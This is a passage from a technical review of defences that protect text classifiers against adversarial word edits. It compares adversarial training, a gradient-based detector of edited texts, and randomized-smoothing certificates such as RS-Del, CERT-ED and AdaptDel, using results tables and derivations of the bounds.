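| No edited texts | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Swaps chosen by gradient | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
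| A combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The fourth column best tests whether the gain carries over to unfamiliar attacks, because none of the models trained on swaps from a masked language model. After the combined training, which also included small changes to the embeddings, the attacker had to make about 70% more of these swaps, but the attack still nearly always succeeded. The reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

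Results were worse for rerankers, which sort search results. Training on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack but made simple edits succeed slightly more often.

Spam filters show a similar pattern. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained filters on some edits and tested them on others, mostly changes to characters. The gain carried over almost completely to edits of the same kind, but much less to homoglyphs, which replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. They recommend combining several different models and flagging a message even if only a minority of them classify it as spam. This catches more edited spam but also causes more false alarms. It would not suit a sentiment classifier, which has no safer label to choose when the models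 disagree.

*destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla classifiers, reports more encouraging results: training on one attack also lowered the success of others, and training on all of them worked best. But the published figures cover only adversarially trained models, and the comparison with undefended models was still under way, so the size of the gain is unknown.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about certificates, has the most relevant test of whole-word insertion. It reports attacks on a classifier trained with FreeLB, which slightly changes the word embeddings during training instead of editing the text. On 200 IMDB reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 73% after BAE's insertions and to 73.5% after CLARE. Testing only insertions would have made the classifier seem fairly robust, but its accuracy fell to 10% after TextFooler's substitutions and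 6% after BERT-ATTACK's.

Adversarial training also assumes that an edited text keeps its original label. Readers often disagree with that label for texts edited by BAE and CLARE, so training on those texts would teach a classifier to ignore some edits that change the sentiment.

### Detecting edited texts

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to recognise texts that somebody has edited to fool it. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the idea that successful attacks leave a text close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects. Their method, published in August 2025, has three steps:

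1. Rank the words by the length of the gradient and take the top 20.
2. Mask each of these words in turn and measure how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves.
3. Give the importance scores and the movements, in the order of the words, to a small LSTM that has learned from labelled examples to separate edited texts from originals.

The movement for word k is

s(k) = 1 − cos(e(x), e(x with word k masked))

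where e is the average of the vectors in the classifier's last layer. In one example, an attacker changes "awful" to "terrible" in a sentence about a film. Masking "awful" in the original moves the representation by 0.014, while masking "terrible" in the edited version moves it by 0.028. The averages over all their experiments are the same two numbers.

Tuck and Verma take this as a sign that the altered words are unusually sensitive. However, masking random words produced almost the same ratio between edited and original texts (1.88, compared with 1.93 for words chosen by gradient). The attacker did not change most of the randomly chosen words in a long review, so the instability seems to affect the whole text. Detection still depended on the choice of words, with accuracy of 89.9% using gradients and 77.4% using random words on Yelp reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool RoBERTa. Part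 of this difference may come from the importance scores, because the random version gave the LSTM no useful scores.

The next table shows the detector's accuracy on sentiment. DeBERTa is another BERT-type encoder, and DeepWordBug is the misspelling attack by Gao and colleagues.

| Attack | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, DeBERTa | Yelp, RoBERTa | Yelp, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 84.5% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 87.0% |
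| TextFooler | 91.9% | 85.9% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 95.8% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

With news articles included, accuracy averaged 88.5% over 18 conditions. Five conditions fell below 85%, all of them with BERT-ATTACK, although Tuck and Verma describe their results as above 85%. BERT-ATTACK's replacements come from a masked language model and fit their context, which probably makes them harder to detect.

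The detector often worked on attacks it hadn't been trained on. After training on TextFooler, its F1 score was 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-ATTACK. After training on DeepWordBug, it scored only 0.649 on BERT-ATTACK, so a detector trained only on misspellings is a poor defence against word substitutions.

None of the three attacks works by inserting or deleting whole words. A deletion leaves no altered word to mask, but the method might still work, since masking even random words revealed the instability. An attacker who knows about the detector could also keep editing after the label changes, until the text is well past the decision boundary, but Tuck and Verma did not test this.

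Half of their test texts were edited, a far higher share than most services would receive. If a detector catches 90% of edited texts and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, then in a set of 10,000 reviews with 100 edited, it flags 90 edited reviews and 990 ordinary ones, so only 8% of its flags are right. The reviews a service receives might cause even more false alarms than IMDB's, because more of them are lukewarm and so are close to the classifier's boundary without any editing. Their detector also needs the classifier's weights to calculate gradients. Masking only five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50.

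### A vote over thinned copies

Certificates rely on a different approach, called randomized smoothing. To classify a text, the program makes many copies of it and deletes each word in each copy with probability d. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels every shortened copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. With d = 0.9, a 230-word review shrinks to about 23 words per copy. The developer trains the base classifier on shortened texts so that it can classify such fragments.

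Voting helps because two similar texts produce many of the same thinned copies. If an attacker inserts one word, nine out of ten copies lose it, and those copies could equally have come from the original text. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) turned this into a guarantee that covers deletions, insertions and substitutions, even though the program only deletes words.

The proof compares the original text x with the edited text x′. Let z be their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Let a be the number of words in x outside z, and b the number of words in x′ outside z. Let m be the probability that the base classifier gives label y to a random copy of x, and let m′ and q be the corresponding probabilities for x′ and z.

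A random copy of x loses all a extra words with probability d^a, and what remains is a random copy of z. The other copies of x have a total probability of 1 − d^a. At most, all of them get label y, so

m ≤ d^a · q + 1 − d^a

Likewise, a random copy of x′ loses all b extra words with probability d^b. In the worst case, no other copy of x′ gets label y, so

m′ ≥ d^b · q

Solving the first inequality for q and putting the result into the second gives

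m′ ≥ d^(b−a) · (m − 1 + d^a)

The bound depends on the base classifier only through m. For r deletions, a = r and b = 0; for r insertions, a = 0 and b = r; and for r substitutions, a = b = r.

### Twenty-six deletions but six insertions

With two classes, the prediction is safe as long as m′ stays above 0.5. The table uses d = 0.9 and m = 0.97.

| Attacker's r edits | Guaranteed probability of the label | Most edits allowed | Probability at that limit | With one more edit |
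|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − m)/d^r | 26 | 0.536 | 0.484 |
| Insertions | m · d^r | 6 | 0.516 | 0.464 |
| Substitutions | m − 1 + d^r | 6 | 0.501 | 0.448 |

Deletions do so little harm because the program would have deleted most of those words anyway. Every thinned copy of the shortened text is also a possible copy of the original, and only 3% of the original's copies get the wrong label. If d is the probability that the program deletes any given word, the copies missing all r of the attacker's deleted words have a total probability of d^r. In the worst case, the mislabeled 3% all fall among these copies, and the share of wrong labels for the shortened text rises to 0.03/d^r. The attacker must delete at least 27 words to push that share past one half.

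Insertions create copies that the original text could never have produced. Because m does not measure how the base classifier labels these copies, the proof has to count them all as wrong. After six insertions, 47% of the copies contain at least one new word. Substitutions combine both problems, so they are the worst case, and the label is safe against any mixture of six edits.

These limits assume that the program measured m on the original text. A deployed classifier usually receives only text that somebody may already have edited, so the limits have to be worked out backwards from that text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that a deletion undoes an insertion, and vice versa. If m is 0.97 for the received text, its label matches the original's even if the attacker inserted up to 26 words, but only if they deleted no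 more than six. The published table in *RS-Del* counts edits in this direction, so its larger limit is for insertions.

### Estimating the vote

A text of n words has 2^n possible thinned copies, so the program has to estimate m from a sample. If 3,900 of 4,000 random copies get label y, the observed share is 0.975, but the true m could be lower. The program therefore uses a 95% lower confidence bound on m, which here is about 0.970. Using 0.975 in the formula would give a guarantee against 28 deletions, but the sample supports only 26.

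The program chooses the label with one sample, usually of 1,000 copies, and estimates m with another. If it used the same copies for both, a label that won by luck would look more secure than it is. Even so, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

### From malware to film reviews

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the edits apply to bytes instead of words. With d = 99.5%, half of the files in one dataset had a certificate for at least 137 byte edits, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Programs have so many bytes that the detector can still recognise malware from the few left after deletion.

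Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted the method to words and to tasks with more than two classes. Their certificate uses the gap between the most common label, with probability m₁, and the runner-up, with probability m₂. The label is safe against r edits of any kind if

d^r ≥ 1 − (m₁ − m₂)/2

Suppose 55% of a message's copies get "joy", 15% get "love", and the rest are spread over other emotions. With d = 0.9, this rule allows two edits. Requiring "joy" to keep more than half of the votes would allow none.

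On IMDB with d = 0.9, smoothing lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.5% to 88.3%. The median certified radius, the number of edits the certificate allows, was two. On a spam dataset with texts of about the same length, the median radius was six, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Six is the maximum for any text at this deletion rate, because d^r must stay above 0.5 even if m is 1.

Film reviews get smaller certificates than spam because less of the text expresses the opinion. A given word, such as "superb", appears in only one in ten thinned copies, so the correct label can't win the vote by much when it depends on that word. Spam has more clues scattered through the text.

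Huang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier directly, which tests it with far more than two edits. This table shows accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews. RanMASK is an earlier method that masks random words instead of deleting them, and its certificate covers only substitutions.

| Attack | Unprotected RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| CLARE | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
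| BAE, insert | 28.1% | 81.9% | 71.1% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 9.2% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| TextFooler | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 30.0% | 45.9% | 49.9% |

CERT-ED was much more robust than the unprotected model, but the test probably exaggerates the difference. An attack that took longer than ten minutes counted as a failure, and every query to a smoothed classifier required 100 predictions. The time limit may also explain why RanMASK did better against insertions, which its certificate does not cover. RanMASK takes about three times as long to run as CERT-ED, so the attacker could make fewer queries before time ran out.

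FreeLB's 73% after BAE's insertions looks like a real improvement on the 28% in the unprotected column, but its 6% and 10% after substitutions are no better than having no defence. This comparison is rough because the two tests had different limits on time and queries.

### Longer texts, higher deletion rates

CERT-ED deletes the same share of words from every text. But a 1,000-word review still has 100 words left at a rate of 0.9, more than the classifier probably needs, while a 20-word review has two. AdaptDel, from November 2025, raises the rate for long texts. On IMDB, the rate for a text of n words is

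d(n) = max(0.9, 1 − 23/n)

Reviews of up to 230 words keep the old deletion rate. Longer reviews shrink to about 23 words, so a 460-word review has a deletion rate of 0.95. This raises the number of edits the guarantee covers from six to about 13.

A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length, which may change its deletion rate. The thinned copies of z then have different probabilities depending on which text they came from, and q is no longer the same for both. Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming the worst case, in which the copies with the right label are the ones whose probability falls most. The program checks every combination of deletions, insertions and substitutions that adds up to one edit, then two, until the guarantee fails. With a constant rate, the result is almost identical to the earlier bound.

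On IMDB, AdaptDel raised the mean certified radius from 2.35 to 2.86, while accuracy fell from 88.3% to 88.0%. (One results table labels these rows as spam, but the figures match the IMDB rows in another.) On Yelp reviews with five grades, the mean radius rose from 0.75 to 0.99 and accuracy fell from 58.6% to 57.0%, compared with 69.3% for the unprotected classifier. At least half of the Yelp reviews had a radius of zero, including all those the classifier got wrong. Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart even with the whole review, and much harder when the classifier sees only a tenth of it.

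Huang and colleagues report that their methods can increase the number of edited texts covered by a typical certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The largest gains were on spam and unreliable news, with AdaptDel+, a version of AdaptDel that tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths. On the IMDB sentiment dataset, AdaptDel only roughly doubled the number.

The developer can get larger certificates by accepting lower accuracy. The table shows AdaptDel's results with different minimum deletion rates.

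| Minimum rate | IMDB accuracy | IMDB mean radius | Yelp accuracy | Yelp mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.6% | 0.34 | 67.9% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 91.3% | 1.01 | 65.3% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 90.6% | 1.61 | 63.1% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| 95% | 85.3% | 4.26 | 48.4% | 1.41 |

On IMDB, raising the guarantee from about one edit to about four lowers accuracy by six percentage points. A service that expects attacks might accept that, but a company that only sorts honest reviews would lose accuracy without gaining anything.

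### Five thousand predictions per text

CERT-ED and AdaptDel use 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. Because the copies are short, AdaptDel takes only about 2.9 seconds per IMDB review on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 3.3 seconds for CERT-ED and 13.3 for RanMASK. These times are for RoBERTa, which is a small model. Making 5,000 calls per review to a large language model would be too expensive for most uses.

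Zargarbashi and colleagues try to avoid most of this computation. Their method certifies a prediction if a simple measure on a single noisy copy, such as the classifier's confidence, is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled texts or images similar to those the classifier will receive. In a test on images, full smoothing certified 70% of them with 2,000 predictions each. Their method certified 56% with 51 predictions each, 50 of them to choose the label.

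The faster method needs less computation because its guarantee is weaker. An ordinary certificate applies to one particular text. The faster method guarantees only that, averaged over many inputs, no more than a chosen share, such as 5%, will be approved after an attacker has changed their prediction. That may be enough for a company that analyses thousands of reviews together, but it offers little protection if a single wrong decision matters.

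### When the label ought to change

A certificate guarantees a prediction stays the same, not that it is right. If a smoothed classifier correctly labels "I did not want this funny film to end" as positive, with a certified radius of one edit, it must give the same label to "I did want this funny film to end", which is negative. *RS-Del* makes the same point with "likes" and "hates", which are one substitution apart. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate for one edit forces a wrong prediction for at least one such neighbour.

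A large radius can therefore be a sign of under-sensitivity, since the classifier would fail any test in which a human editor reverses the opinion within that many edits. The problem is smaller for IMDB, where a single "not" among 230 words seldom decides the label. In an SST-2 sentence, two edits are often enough to reverse the opinion, and a classifier that ignored them would be wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to single words is why IMDB lost more accuracy than their other four datasets.

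Earlier certificates avoided much of this conflict by covering only synonym substitutions, which rarely change the correct label. But they don't apply if an attacker inserts or deletes even one word. A certificate that covered harmless insertions such as "very" but not "never" would need a reliable way to tell which edits preserve the label.

This conflict doesn't arise for author gender, because the correct label never changes. The difficulty is that short texts can be left with few or no words. With d = 0.9, a 14-word tweet keeps 1.4 words on average, and 23% of its thinned copies are empty.
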